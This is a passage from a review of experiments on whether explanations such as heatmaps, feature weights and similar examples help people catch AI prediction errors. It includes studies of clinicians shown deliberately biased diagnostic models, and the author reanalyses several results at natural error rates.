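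Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested individual errors. They showed 320 people an image, a classifier's label for it and the classifier's confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants also saw a heatmap from GradCAM or Extremal Perturbation, two methods that highlight the parts of an image that influenced the classifier. Others saw a heatmap from a program that finds the most prominent object in a photograph without using the classifier. A final group saw the three most similar training images with the predicted label. Half of the participants judged images from ImageNet, which covers a thousand kinds of animals and objects, and the rest judged dog breeds. In both sets, the classifier had labelled a third of the images correctly and a third incorrectly, and the researchers had slightly altered the remaining third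 to fool it.

| Shown with the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and object-finder heatmap | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the real heatmaps did not significantly outperform the unrelated ones. On dog breeds, people who saw Extremal Perturbation did significantly worse than people who saw no heatmap or an unrelated one. Nguyen and colleagues note that the heatmaps often covered a large part of the dog's body without highlighting the details that distinguish breeds. Whether a heatmap highlighted the right object also made little difference to people's accuracy, and the correlation between the two was never above 0.22.

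### Three routes to overruling a model

These experiments show that people often fail to use explanations but not how they go wrong. The think-aloud study by Chen, Liao and colleagues gives some idea. Thirteen people judged incomes and thirteen judged professions from online biographies. After five practice cases with feedback, they judged 16 cases alone. They then judged the same 16 with the model's help, eight with LIME weights and eight with two similar past cases, for which they saw both the model's prediction and the true answer. The recordings contain three routes to overruling the model:

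1. The person has a strong view about the outcome, and the prediction contradicts it, as with the participant who knew about truck drivers' pay.
2. The person disagrees with the explanation. For example, one participant objected that the model had picked up the word "university" in a biography and missed "adjunct".
3. The person sees a sign that the prediction is unreliable, such as a heavy weight on gender or a mistake about a very similar case.

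The usual hope for feature-importance explanations depends on the second route. All three can also lead people to reject a right prediction.

Because participants had judged every case alone first, it is possible to see what the model's help did to their answers. This table adds the two tasks together:

| First answer | Model | Finally right, with feature weights | Finally right, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
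| Right | Right | 89 of 95 | 88 of 88 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 of 35 | 26 of 42 |
| Right | Wrong | 13 of 31 | 24 of 38 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 of 47 | 10 of 40 |

The third row matters most for error detection. It covers cases where the person's first answer was right and the model was wrong, so the person only had to keep their answer. With feature weights, people did so in only 13 of 31 cases (6 of 14 for incomes and 7 of 17 for biographies).

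In eight of the other 18 cases, they said they had no strong view of their own and deferred to the model. In six, they thought the explanation made sense, sometimes after considering only some of the features. In the last four, all biographies, they disagreed with the explanation (some found the highlighted words meaningless) but accepted the prediction anyway.

Chen, Liao and colleagues conclude that feature weights disrupt people's own judgement. A bar chart draws attention to features a person might otherwise ignore. She then tries to judge whether each bar is the right length, which few people can do, and begins to doubt her correct answer. In the biographies, the highlights were on the text itself. One participant complained that this made them "think less", and another skimmed the coloured words instead of reading.

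The same habit also led people to abandon right answers when the model agreed with them. This happened in 6 of 95 cases with feature weights and never with examples. It was mostly because the person objected to a detail, such as occupation having too little weight.

But no group in the study saw predictions without explanations, so participants might have lost some of the 18 answers after seeing the prediction alone. The participant clearly found the explanation convincing in only six of the 18 cases.

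In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the influence of the AI's answer from that of an explanation by revealing them in stages. They gave 27 students visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern is missing. The students answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing either a heatmap or a written explanation from a language model.

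| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Students became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, with little change in confidence. The explanation then made them more confident but about as accurate as before. When the AI was wrong and had contradicted a student's first answer, students were right 33.67% of the time both before and after seeing the explanation. These results suggest that much of the persuasion comes from the prediction alone, and that the explanation then makes people more confident in whatever answer they have chosen. However, students had already committed to an answer twice before they saw the explanation, so the procedure may have understated the effect it would have if everything were shown at once.

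Cohen and colleagues then tested 100 people in separate groups on similar puzzles, this time showing everything together. People who worked alone were right 24.6% of the time, and those with the AI's answer were right 53.5% to 60.5% of the time. Adding a heatmap, a written explanation or the AI's probabilities made no significant difference.

### Why examples worked better than weights

In the income task of Chen, Liao and colleagues, examples raised accuracy by ten points, but feature weights did not raise it. On biographies, people were right 60.0% of the time alone, 64.4% with feature weights and 71.2% with examples.

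The two kinds of explanation led to different results only when the model was wrong. When it was right, participants gave the right answer in 114 of 130 cases with each kind. When it was wrong, they gave the right answer in 34 of 78 cases with examples, down from 38 when working alone, and in 16 of 78 with feature weights, down from 31.

The examples had a big advantage because they came with true answers. In 23 cases, the model had been wrong about both of the similar past cases. It was wrong about the current case in all 23, and participants got 20 of them right. They caught only 14 of the other 55 errors, or 25%, which is not much better than the 21% they caught with feature weights. Most of the benefit seems to have come from seeing that the model had been wrong both times before. We would expect something like this from Theorem 2, because true answers, unlike LIME weights, are information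 from outside the model.

How researchers choose the examples also matters. Chen, Liao and colleagues mention an earlier study by Wang and Yin in which examples did not improve decisions compared with feature weights. That study only used examples that the model had got right, so participants never saw a mistake that could have warned them about the model.

Examples can also help by showing what a label means. When the classifier in the study by Nguyen and colleagues labeled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, the heatmap highlighted the bird, which didn't help people see the error. Three photographs of lorikeets showed a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater didn't have. Such examples were less useful for dog breeds, where the wrong breed can look almost the same as the right one.

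In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) used feature importance to choose which examples to show people, instead of showing them the feature importance itself. The 98 participants, who had no background in the Indian script Kannada, judged whether a model had correctly read 36 handwritten Kannada digits. The model had misread half of them. With each image, participants saw three training images of the digit the model had predicted. One group saw the nearest neighbours of the image they were judging. For the other group, Ford and Keane used LIME and a related measure of overall importance to find the regions that matter most for each digit, then chose the training images that looked most typical in those regions.

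| | Nearest neighbours | Chosen by feature importance |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness rating of wrong predictions (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Correctness rating of right predictions (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Accurate judgements | 65% | 70% |
| Seconds per digit | 15.7 | 12.9 |

People became more doubtful only about the wrong predictions, so their discernment improved, not just their suspicion. It is less clear that feature importance caused the improvement. The published formula compares each training image with an average image of the digit and doesn't use the image the participant is judging. If applied to all the training images of a digit, it would choose the same three every time the model predicted that digit. A card with three typical examples of each digit, picked by someone who reads Kannada, might work just as well. Ford and Keane also didn't include a group that saw highlights or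 a group that saw no explanation.

Highlighting the important part of an example may make model errors harder to notice. In *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023), people rated some misclassifications as more correct when the example was highlighted (3.04 against 2.83). In one of these, the classifier had labelled a "pot pie" image as a lemon, and the highlighted part was the lemon's pulp. The evidence is weak, because the researchers chose these images after seeing the ratings and the p-value of 0.036 comes from a one-sided test.

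### The same results at a natural error rate

Chen, Liao and colleagues report complementary performance in both tasks when participants saw examples, but their sample included extra model errors. Their published counts can be used to reweight the results to the natural error rate. In the income task, the model is normally right 80.8% of the time. Participants who saw examples were right in 59 of the 65 cases where the model was right and 15 of the 39 where it was wrong, so their estimated accuracy at the natural error rate is 0.808 × 0.908 + 0.192 × 0.385 = 80.7%.

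| | Model alone | With feature weights | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes, as tested | 62.5% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Incomes, natural rate | 80.8% | 73.1% | 80.7% |
| Biographies, as tested | 62.5% | 64.4% | 71.2% |
| Biographies, natural rate | 75.4% | 73.0% | 75.8% |

The gain of nearly nine points over the model would disappear. People shown examples would do about as well as if they had accepted every prediction, and people shown feature weights would do worse. This assumes they would treat right and wrong predictions as they did in the study. They would probably trust a more accurate model more, which would help them when it is right and hurt them when it is wrong.

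The examples contained more information than people used. Someone who rejected a prediction only when the model had been wrong about both similar cases would have caught 13 of the 39 income errors without rejecting any of the 65 correct predictions. At the natural error rate, this would give an accuracy of about 87%. The estimate depends on only 13 answers, but showing a simple written rule next to the examples seems worth testing.

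Nguyen and colleagues did their own reweighting, using only unaltered images. Their baseline was a rule that accepts a label whenever the classifier's confidence is above a threshold. On ImageNet, this rule judged about 80.8% of the labels correctly, compared with about 84.8% for people who saw the confidence score and about 88.8% for the best heatmap group. So heatmaps that had made almost no difference in the error-heavy sample improved accuracy by up to four points over the confidence score at natural error rates. One reason may be that people who saw explanations tended to accept more labels, which helps when most labels are right. But people who saw the object-finder heatmaps tended to reject more, and they also beat the rule by at least about six points. This suggests that the gain, whatever its cause, didn't require information about the classifier.

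For dog breeds, the rule was right 81.1% of the time. People did worse with the confidence score alone and with every kind of heatmap. Only those who saw similar images did better (82.9%).

### What people do with the weights

In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied how people reason from feature weights when predicting a model's output. They had 20 students think aloud and then tested 335 people online, with five features per case. Some participants saw signed bars, which show whether each feature pushed for or against an answer. Others saw only how strongly each feature supported the model's answer, without knowing which answer that was.

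When the students saw signed bars, they all added them up, which is roughly how SHAP's arithmetic works. When they saw unsigned scores, they had to improvise a method. Some guessed the direction of each feature's effect and added up the effects. Others remembered earlier cases with similar values on the important features. A few looked for patterns in the scores alone, which is a mistake because a score means little without the feature's value.

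Bin Rawshan and colleagues turned each strategy into a computer model of a person who gradually forgets past cases and compares new cases with the ones she still remembers. They checked which model best matched each online participant. Among participants who saw unsigned scores and weren't guessing, 22% to 35% of sessions, depending on the data set, best matched a strategy that ignores the explanation.

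The paper reports that these models fit people's answers better than standard machine-learning models do. For signed bars, this depends on the measure, because a plain neural network did better on the one that penalises complexity (21.3 against 25.7, lower is better). The evidence that CoAX captures people's reasoning is therefore weaker for signed bars.

Participants who saw signed bars best predicted the model's output, but this doesn't make signed bars good for catching errors. Adding up the bars gives the model's prediction, which a person checking for errors can already see. To find an error, she has to judge whether individual bars make sense, which is the second route to overruling a model. Signed bars at least show her the direction of each feature's effect, which unsigned highlights leave out.

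### What could explain the mixed results

Nguyen and colleagues provide the best evidence that the task matters, because they used the same classifier and methods for both ImageNet and dog-breed images. An explanation that points to part of an image is only useful to someone who knows what should be there. At natural error rates, heatmaps helped with ImageNet, where people know what most of the objects look like, but with dog breeds they didn't help enough to match a simple confidence rule.

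Tasks also differ in how easily people can check an explanation. In a third experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people logic questions from the American law school admission test. Written explanations from a language model raised accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%, and the share of AI errors that people corrected rose from 27.5% to 47.5%. The same kind of explanation had not helped with visual puzzles in an earlier experiment. It is easier to follow a verbal argument and notice errors in it than to check a paragraph against a pattern of shapes. The two experiments also used different AI models, so the task may not be the only reason for the difference.

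Any display that makes people agree with the model more often will look helpful when the model is more accurate than they are and harmful when it is less accurate. In the toxicity experiment, people working alone were right 54.4% of the time and the model 37.5%, so agreeing with it more often could hardly have helped them.

Feature weights led people in the think-aloud study to give up right answers, even though they had to talk through every decision with a researcher listening. Inattention therefore doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, although the participants who judged toxic comments spent only about ten seconds on each. Technical knowledge doesn't seem to solve the problem either. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated their ImageNet test with 11 machine-learning researchers, the five who saw GradCAM heatmaps were right 68.0% of the time, slightly less than ordinary participants,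 and the six who saw similar images were right 76.7% of the time. People also can't easily tell what helps them. Eleven of the 26 think-aloud participants preferred feature weights, but seven of those eleven did better with examples.

Many of these comparisons rest on few cases. In the think-aloud study, participants were right at first and the model was wrong in only 31 cases with feature weights and 38 with examples. They kept their right answer in 42% of the former and 63% of the latter. Even if we treat every answer as independent, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −2 to 44 percentage points. The participants had also judged every case before, which may have strengthened their own views. Chen, Liao and colleagues advise readers to look at the trends and not to rely on the p-values.

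The comparison between weights and examples also changes two things at once, because the examples show both similar cases and their true answers. A follow-up could show one group the two similar cases with their true answers, a second group the same cases without the answers, and a third group feature weights and the model's record on similar cases. If the third group caught as many errors as the first, the benefit would come from the true answers, and designers could add them to a feature-importance display.

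## When plausible explanations come with wrong predictions, and odd ones with right predictions

Several experiments have tested how people react when a wrong prediction comes with a plausible explanation, or a right prediction with an odd one.

### Plausible, faithful, correct

Plausibility is how reasonable an explanation looks to a person, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what drove the model's prediction. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) distinguish agreement with human intuition from agreement with the model's inner workings. Both differ from the correctness of the prediction, which is whether it matches the facts.

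Their experiment includes a plausible explanation for a wrong answer. A language model read a passage about Genghis Khan and had to find the title he received after his death. It answered "founder of the Yuan dynasty" instead of "Khagan". The highlights included "posthumously declared", which comes just before the model's answer in the passage. A reader who skims may well accept the answer because the highlighted "posthumously" matches the question.

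Any two of the three properties can come apart:

| Mismatch | Example |
|---|---|
| Plausible but unfaithful | Highlights that a person drew, presented as the AI's own |
| Faithful but implausible | A patient ID highlighted for a model that relies on it |
| Plausible, wrong prediction | The highlights on the Genghis Khan passage |
| Implausible, right prediction | A negative review of a car part, labelled "negative" because of the word "fit" |
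| Faithful, wrong prediction | A husky labelled "wolf", with the snow highlighted |
| Unfaithful, right prediction | A right answer about a video, shown with evidence for a different question |

Experiments that try to change one property of an explanation often change another as well. For example, random highlights are unfaithful, but they also tend to look odd. If people distrust them, it must be because they look odd, since people can't see on the screen whether highlights are faithful.

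### Comparing an explanation with your own

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, proposed a theory of what people do with a heatmap. They assume that without an explanation, people expect an AI to give the same answer they would. When people see a heatmap, they compare it with the one they would have given for each possible answer. The closer the match, the more likely they think it is that the AI gave that answer. In simplified form,

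P(c | e) ∝ P(c) · exp(−λ · d(e, e_c)).

Here c is a possible answer, e is the explanation on the screen, e_c is the explanation the person would have given for c, and d is the distance between e and e_c. P(c) is how likely the person thought c was beforehand, and λ sets how quickly a poor match counts against an answer. The exponential comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard's work on how people generalise from one thing to similar things. Yang, Folke and Shafto tested the theory in a preregistered study of image classification, and the theory matched people's guesses about the AI's answers well.

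To apply the theory to the 24-year-old with the master's degree, suppose the checker can't see the prediction but is 80% sure that the model predicted "above $50,000". She would give education as the reason for "above" and age as the reason for "below". If the explanation is age, the distance is 0 for "below" and, say, 1 for "above". With λ = 2, the weight is 0.8 × 0.135 = 0.108 for "above" and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for "below". She now thinks it 65% likely that the model predicted "below".

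If the explanation highlights a patient ID instead, it is equally far from both of her own explanations, so the two exponentials cancel and she is back at 80%. The theory predicts that an explanation that makes no sense for any answer won't change her mind, so a highlighted patient ID wouldn't by itself make her suspect an error.

But Yang, Folke and Shafto asked people to guess the AI's answer, whereas someone looking for errors can already see it. To get from one to the other we have to add an assumption: she treats a good match between the explanation and her own explanation for that prediction as a sign that the prediction is right. The theory then predicts the following:

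| Mismatch | What she does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible explanation, wrong prediction | Becomes more willing to accept | Overreliance |
| Odd explanation, right prediction | Becomes more willing to reject | Underreliance |
| Plausible but unfaithful | Reacts as if it were faithful | Thinks she understands a model that works differently |
| Faithful but odd | Dismisses it | Fails to learn how the model works |

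Faithfulness doesn't appear in the formula, so it can affect her only by making the explanation look better or worse. She reacts the same way to a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction as to an unfaithful one if both are equally close to the explanation she would have given.

The theory also implies that explanations have little effect on people who are already confident. If the checker starts out 99% confident instead of 80%, the age explanation only lowers her confidence to 93%. This fits the income experiment, where an odd explanation lowered agreement with expected predictions by seven points.

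Pafla and colleagues noticed something similar in themselves while preparing their study. They thought a machine's highlights were good when it marked the words they would have picked, and felt frustrated when it didn't. They call this "explanation confirmation bias".

### How odd explanations hurt a model's reputation

In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) tested whether odd explanations make people underestimate a model. They had 60 students review 40 photographs of cats and dogs with labels from a simulated classifier. The classifier got 95% of the labels right for some students (two errors) and 70% for others (twelve errors). A third saw no explanations, a third saw boxes around eyes, ears, snouts and paws, and the rest saw boxes around the background or nondescript patches of fur. The researchers drew the boxes by hand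 and revised them until pilot raters agreed on which ones made sense.

Afterwards, the students predicted whether the classifier would get each of 50 new photographs right, this time without labels or boxes. They also estimated its accuracy as a percentage. Those who had seen meaningless boxes gave lower estimates on both measures, whichever accuracy they had observed. They were significantly below both other groups on the photograph measure, but for the percentage estimate the paper reports a significant difference only from the group without explanations.

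The paper plots the size of the underestimates but doesn't state it in percentage points. If the other two groups gave similar estimates, the test statistics imply that the students with meaningless boxes were roughly 1.4 standard deviations lower on the photograph measure and 0.8 lower on the direct one. These effects are large but imprecisely estimated, because each of the six combinations had only about ten students.

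These students could tell cats from dogs, so they had seen how often the classifier was right, but the boxes still lowered their estimates of its accuracy. Nourani and colleagues treat the lower estimates as a mistake.

The direct estimates were probably mistaken. But in the photograph measure, people answered questions about new pictures, and someone who has seen a classifier rely on trees and grass has good reason to expect errors on those. The husky classifier would have done badly on photographs taken in summer.

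In this experiment, odd explanations lowered the estimates, but meaningful boxes did not raise them above those of the group without explanations.

In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020) studied how people decide whether to accept a model's answers, which is a different task from estimating its accuracy. They used a real system that answered yes-or-no questions about cooking videos, such as whether the person cut an orange on a plate. Each of the 160 participants got 20 questions, 16 of which the system answered correctly. One group worked without the AI, and a second saw only its answers. A third also saw the system's explanations, which marked the relevant parts of the video and listed the actions and objects the system had detected there. The fourth saw explanations that belonged to other questions.

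People with the real explanations made the fewest errors. People with the swapped ones made more errors than those who saw only the answers, and even more than those who worked without the AI. They also agreed with the system less often. The formulas for agreement (A) and joint accuracy (J) show what this means. Adding them gives

A + J = 2p · a(right) + (1 − p).

The system's accuracy p was the same for everyone, so if A and J both fell, a(right) must have fallen too. People with swapped explanations therefore rejected more right answers, which is underreliance. Nourani and colleagues add that these people weren't overrelying, but that doesn't follow, because they may also have accepted more wrong answers if their accuracy fell further than their agreement.

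In the paper's interpretation, the poor explanations made people mistrust the system. A simpler possibility is that the explanations sent them to the wrong part of the video. Someone who jumps to the marked segment, sees no orange and answers "no" has made an error without trusting the system any less. This would also explain why people given poor explanations were faster than people given none, and why their estimates of the system's accuracy were no lower than anyone else's.

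### Faithfulness that nobody can see

In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) varied both the faithfulness of the explanations and the accuracy of the classifier. Their participants (286 after exclusions) sorted 15 tweets into offensive and inoffensive, then sorted the same tweets again with a classifier's labels shown. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Participants saw highlights on four words that had driven the label, on four random words, or on none.

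The researchers checked the highlights by deleting all the other words and running the classifier again. With the faithful highlights, it gave the same label at least 97% of the time. With the random highlights, it did so 72% to 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Random highlights on a short text are therefore only partly unfaithful.

People's stated trust in the classifier depended most on its accuracy. Highlights never raised that trust. With the 97% classifier, both kinds of highlights lowered it from 3.0 to 2.7 on a five-point scale. With the 76% classifier, only random highlights lowered it, from 2.6 to 2.2.

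What people did with the 97% classifier was different. When it was wrong, people with faithful highlights switched from the truth to its label in 36% of the possible cases, compared with 17% for random highlights and 6% for none. This is what the theory predicts if the faithful highlights mostly fell on words that people would have picked themselves. But each person saw only about one wrong label, so with roughly 32 people per group, the gap between 36% and 6% comes down to about ten people. With the 76% classifier, which gave everyone three or four wrong labels, the gap disappeared:

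| 76% classifier, share of possible cases | Faithful | Random | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to its label when it was right | 27% | 19% | 33% |
| Switched to its label when it was wrong | 12% | 13% | 11% |
| Switched away from its label when it was wrong | 9% | 19% | 5% |
| Switched away from its label when it was right | 1% | 5% | 1% |

Random highlights made people more likely to abandon the classifier's label, whether it was wrong or right, and less likely to adopt a correct one. This looks more like general suspicion than an ability to spot errors.

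In all these studies, unfaithful explanations could also look odd. Baer and colleagues avoided this with a task in which nobody has intuitions. They showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, depending on whether a short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. The rest of the line had random peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people needed the heatmap to find the stretch that mattered. The heatmap covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of that stretch, depending on how far the researchers had moved it sideways. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike. After 20 practice lines with feedback, people predicted the AI's class for 20 more.

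| Overlap with the right stretch | Predicted the AI correctly | Said they understood how it works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | not given in the text |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

Guessing gives 50%, so heatmaps that were 30% wrong barely helped. It is unclear whether people did worse when the heatmaps went from 100% to 85% correct, because the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a 15-point drop to a gain of about 2 points. Even with perfect heatmaps, only 23 of 51 people got at least 80% right.

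Faithfulness therefore matters for understanding a model. But about two in five people shown badly misplaced heatmaps said they understood the AI, although their predictions were close to chance. They had no explanation of their own to compare with, so they had little to warn them that something was wrong. The experiment can't show how faithfulness affects error detection, because the simulated AI never made a mistake. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the AI's correctness separately in a future study.

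### Helpful highlights on wrong answers

Pafla and colleagues asked 40 people to answer questions about short passages and to highlight the words that supported their answers, or to explain the answers in writing. They then gave 136 other people eight questions each, with answers and explanations that supposedly all came from an AI. Half the answers were wrong. Some participants saw the human highlights, and others saw highlights from one of two machine methods, integrated gradients or conservative LRP. The machine highlights were scattered across the passage and overlapped little with the human ones.

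People found the human highlights more helpful than either machine method, by 1.2 points on a five-point scale in the case of integrated gradients. They were no better at judging the answers:

| Highlights | Answers judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Human | 71.9% |
| Only the answer itself | 71.7% |
| Conservative LRP | 72.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 80.8% |
| None | 79.2% |

People got the best results with the least helpful highlights. Pafla and colleagues suspect that these highlights made people read more carefully, and people did take longer with them. But the differences between the groups were not significant (p = 0.28). If we treat all the answers as independent, the 95% confidence interval for human highlights against none runs from 18 points worse to 3 points better. The group shown human highlights could also have seen different wrong answers, taken from people's mistakes, which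 may have been more tempting.

The paper's main evidence for harm is a set of correlations. People who trusted the AI more judged fewer answers correctly (r = −0.38), and so did people who found the explanations more helpful (r = −0.26). But good explanations may not have misled anyone. Trust was rated at the end, so someone who had spotted four wrong answers had good reason to report low trust. The correlations also depend on the mix of right and wrong answers. People accepted 95% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones, so nearly all their mistakes came from accepting wrong answers. If few of the answers had been wrong, people who trusted the AI more might have scored best.

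The ratings fit the theory better. People rated human highlights above integrated gradients only when the answer was right. When the answer is right, another person's highlights probably fall where the reader would have put them. When it is wrong, the highlights support something the reader may not believe. People also rated every kind of explanation as better when the answer was right. Explanations are meant to help people judge the answer, but to some extent people were using the answer to rate the explanation.

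Other participants in the same experiment saw written explanations from ChatGPT, which the researchers had asked to justify every answer as correct, even the wrong ones. They judged 67.5% of the answers correctly, compared with 72.5% for people without explanations. This suggests that the problem may extend beyond feature importance, but the difference is six answers out of 120. Written explanations clearly helped with the law school questions that Cohen and colleagues used, so fluent text doesn't always do harm.

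*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether explanations help people detect errors, using bar charts designed to reveal them. In the experiment, 218 people in Germany read six CVs and rated how well each applicant suited an office job. They also saw an algorithm's suitability scores, which were accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half of the participants also saw bar charts of how five features, such as grades and English skills, had raised or lowered each score. For the wrong scores, the bars contradicted the CV. For instance, one applicant had an above-average final grade, but the chart showed it strongly lowering the score.

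People found the wrong scores more surprising than the accurate ones, with average ratings of 3.36 and 2.74 on a five-point scale of unexpectedness. Their own ratings were also further from the wrong scores (27 points away on average, against 15 for the accurate ones). But the bar charts did not make the wrong scores more surprising. People who saw the charts gave ratings closer to the wrong scores than people who didn't, while the charts made little difference for accurate scores.

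This last finding is exploratory, and the paper overstates its statistical significance. It gives p < 0.001 for the interaction, but the reported F(1, 216) = 7.40 corresponds to p ≈ 0.007. The effect is also small, since having a chart accounted for about 3% of the variation in how far people moved from the wrong scores.

This only appears to contradict the theory. The charts were odd only to someone who compared each bar with the CV and saw a good grade listed as a weakness. To everyone else, a row of negative bars next to a low score looked consistent. Checking whether an explanation fits the prediction is much quicker than checking whether it fits the case, and it can fit the first without fitting the second. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that having an explanation may in itself have made the algorithm more convincing, and people with charts did report understanding it better.

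### Valid features that look wrong

The opposite problem arises when a feature predicts the answer but looks as if it shouldn't. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, found many such features in models that sort Amazon reviews into positive and negative. For example, "problems" counts towards a positive review because satisfied customers write "no more problems", and "fit" counts towards a negative one because people reviewing car parts mostly mention fit when a part doesn't fit.

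To find these words automatically, the researchers asked a language model how likely each word was to sound positive. They then looked for words where its answer clashed with the review model or was close to undecided. Its answers correlated at 0.91 with the judgements of 300 participants on a separate set of words, so it was a good stand-in for human intuition.

Each participant then saw four unintuitive words, judged whether each pointed to a positive or negative review, and said whether an AI should treat it as strong evidence. The right answer to the second question was always yes, because removing any of these words made the model significantly worse. Without help, people got the direction right half the time. They got both answers right only a quarter of the time, so they rejected as strong evidence half of the words whose direction they had judged correctly.

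People would also get these scores by tossing a coin for each question. If their intuitions had reliably misled them, they would have got the direction wrong more than half the time. So the results show that people had no idea what to make of these words, not that they were firmly against them. They judged single words and never saw a prediction, so we can't tell from the study how many right predictions they would have rejected. The number could be large, though, because the review models were right about 90% of the time.

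Qu and colleagues tested three ways to explain the words. One was a pie chart of the positive and negative reviews containing the word. Another was a list of 25 reviews of each kind. The third was a set of typical phrases. For "minutes", these included "5 minutes to install" on the positive side and "broke within minutes" on the negative side. All three draw on reviews whose true ratings are known, so they add information from outside the model.

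The pie chart made people more accurate on both questions, but they didn't find it helpful or trustworthy. They were also no better at describing situations where someone would use the word that way, so they had accepted the association without understanding it. Showing people the phrases and the pie chart together improved their accuracy, their descriptions and their opinion of the system.

The difference between accepting and understanding would matter if people had to catch errors. Suppose a customer complains about "constant problems with the battery", and the model labels the review positive because of the word "problems". The pie chart would make the mistake look correct, since most reviews with that word are positive. The phrases could help the reader catch it, because "problems with" is on the negative list and "no more problems" is on the positive one. Nobody in this study had to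 judge such a review, but an experiment that included whole misclassified reviews along with correctly classified ones could test whether the phrases help people accept right predictions without accepting wrong ones.

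## Testing clinicians with wrong AI advice

Feature-importance explanations should help doctors most. According to Theorem 2, an explanation can reveal a model error only to someone who knows something about the task, and doctors know which parts of an X-ray matter for pneumonia. They can also use the help, because many diagnoses are so hard that a doctor who disagrees with a model can't be sure which of them is wrong. If a heatmap shows that the model relied on the patient's collarbones, the doctor can discount its diagnosis without being certain of her own.

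Doctors have relevant medical knowledge, so if explanations don't help them catch errors, lack of knowledge is unlikely to be the reason. But this is a strong test only if the explanation shows that the model relied on a feature it shouldn't have, and the explanations in several clinical studies don't show this.

### Diagnosing pneumonia from bones

A 2023 study in the medical journal *JAMA* does meet it. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan recruited physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. Each clinician saw nine vignettes, or short case files, of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette included the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely the patient was to have each of three conditions, pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive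 pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient could have more than one.

As The Hospitalist reports, the first two cases came without AI, the next six came with AI scores, and the last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. In three of the six AI cases, all the scores came from a standard model. In the other three, the score for one diagnosis came from a deliberately biased model. trials.co's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial registration, lists three biases, and each clinician met only one of them:

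| Diagnosis | Patients to whom the biased model always gave a high score |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Aged 80 or older |
| Heart failure | Body mass index of 30 or more |
| COPD | X-ray altered by an image filter |

Half of the clinicians also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap on the X-ray whenever a score was above 50 out of 100. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows a heatmap from a model that the researchers had trained to predict age but presented as a predictor of pneumonia. The heatmap highlights the bones, not the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered such explanations obvious and expected clinicians to notice that the model wasn't working properly.

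AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* says the study included 572 clinicians, while the University of Michigan says 457. The smaller number is the better one to use because it matches both the actual enrolment in the trial registration and the number of clinicians randomised, with 231 assigned to see scores alone and 226 to see scores with heatmaps. The other 115 probably started the survey but dropped out before randomisation.

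| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, heatmaps improved clinicians' accuracy by 2.3 points, which Healthcare Dive reports as nonsignificant. The 95% confidence interval is about −3 to 7 points if we count one biased diagnosis in each of three cases and treat the answers as independent. So the heatmaps may have had no effect, or may have restored more than half of the accuracy lost to the biased model. They clearly didn't restore all of it, although the researchers had made the flaw as visible as they could.

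Most of the loss was in specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. This makes sense, because the biased model could only err by scoring patients too high. When an 82-year-old did have pneumonia, the model's high score was correct but for a bad reason, and a clinician who dismissed the score because of the highlighted bones could have missed the disease.

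Heatmaps also raised accuracy by 1.5 points with the standard model. Both gains are small enough to be due to chance. If they are real, heatmaps helped clinicians get slightly better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

The results also give a rough estimate of what share of biased scores a hospital could tolerate. The AI lowers average accuracy once more than about 20% of cases have a biased score without heatmaps (2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) = 0.20), or about 33% with heatmaps. The comparisons with "no AI" are less reliable than the comparison between the randomised groups, because everyone saw the cases without AI first and may have improved or tired by the later ones.

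### Wrong antidepressants with sensible reasons

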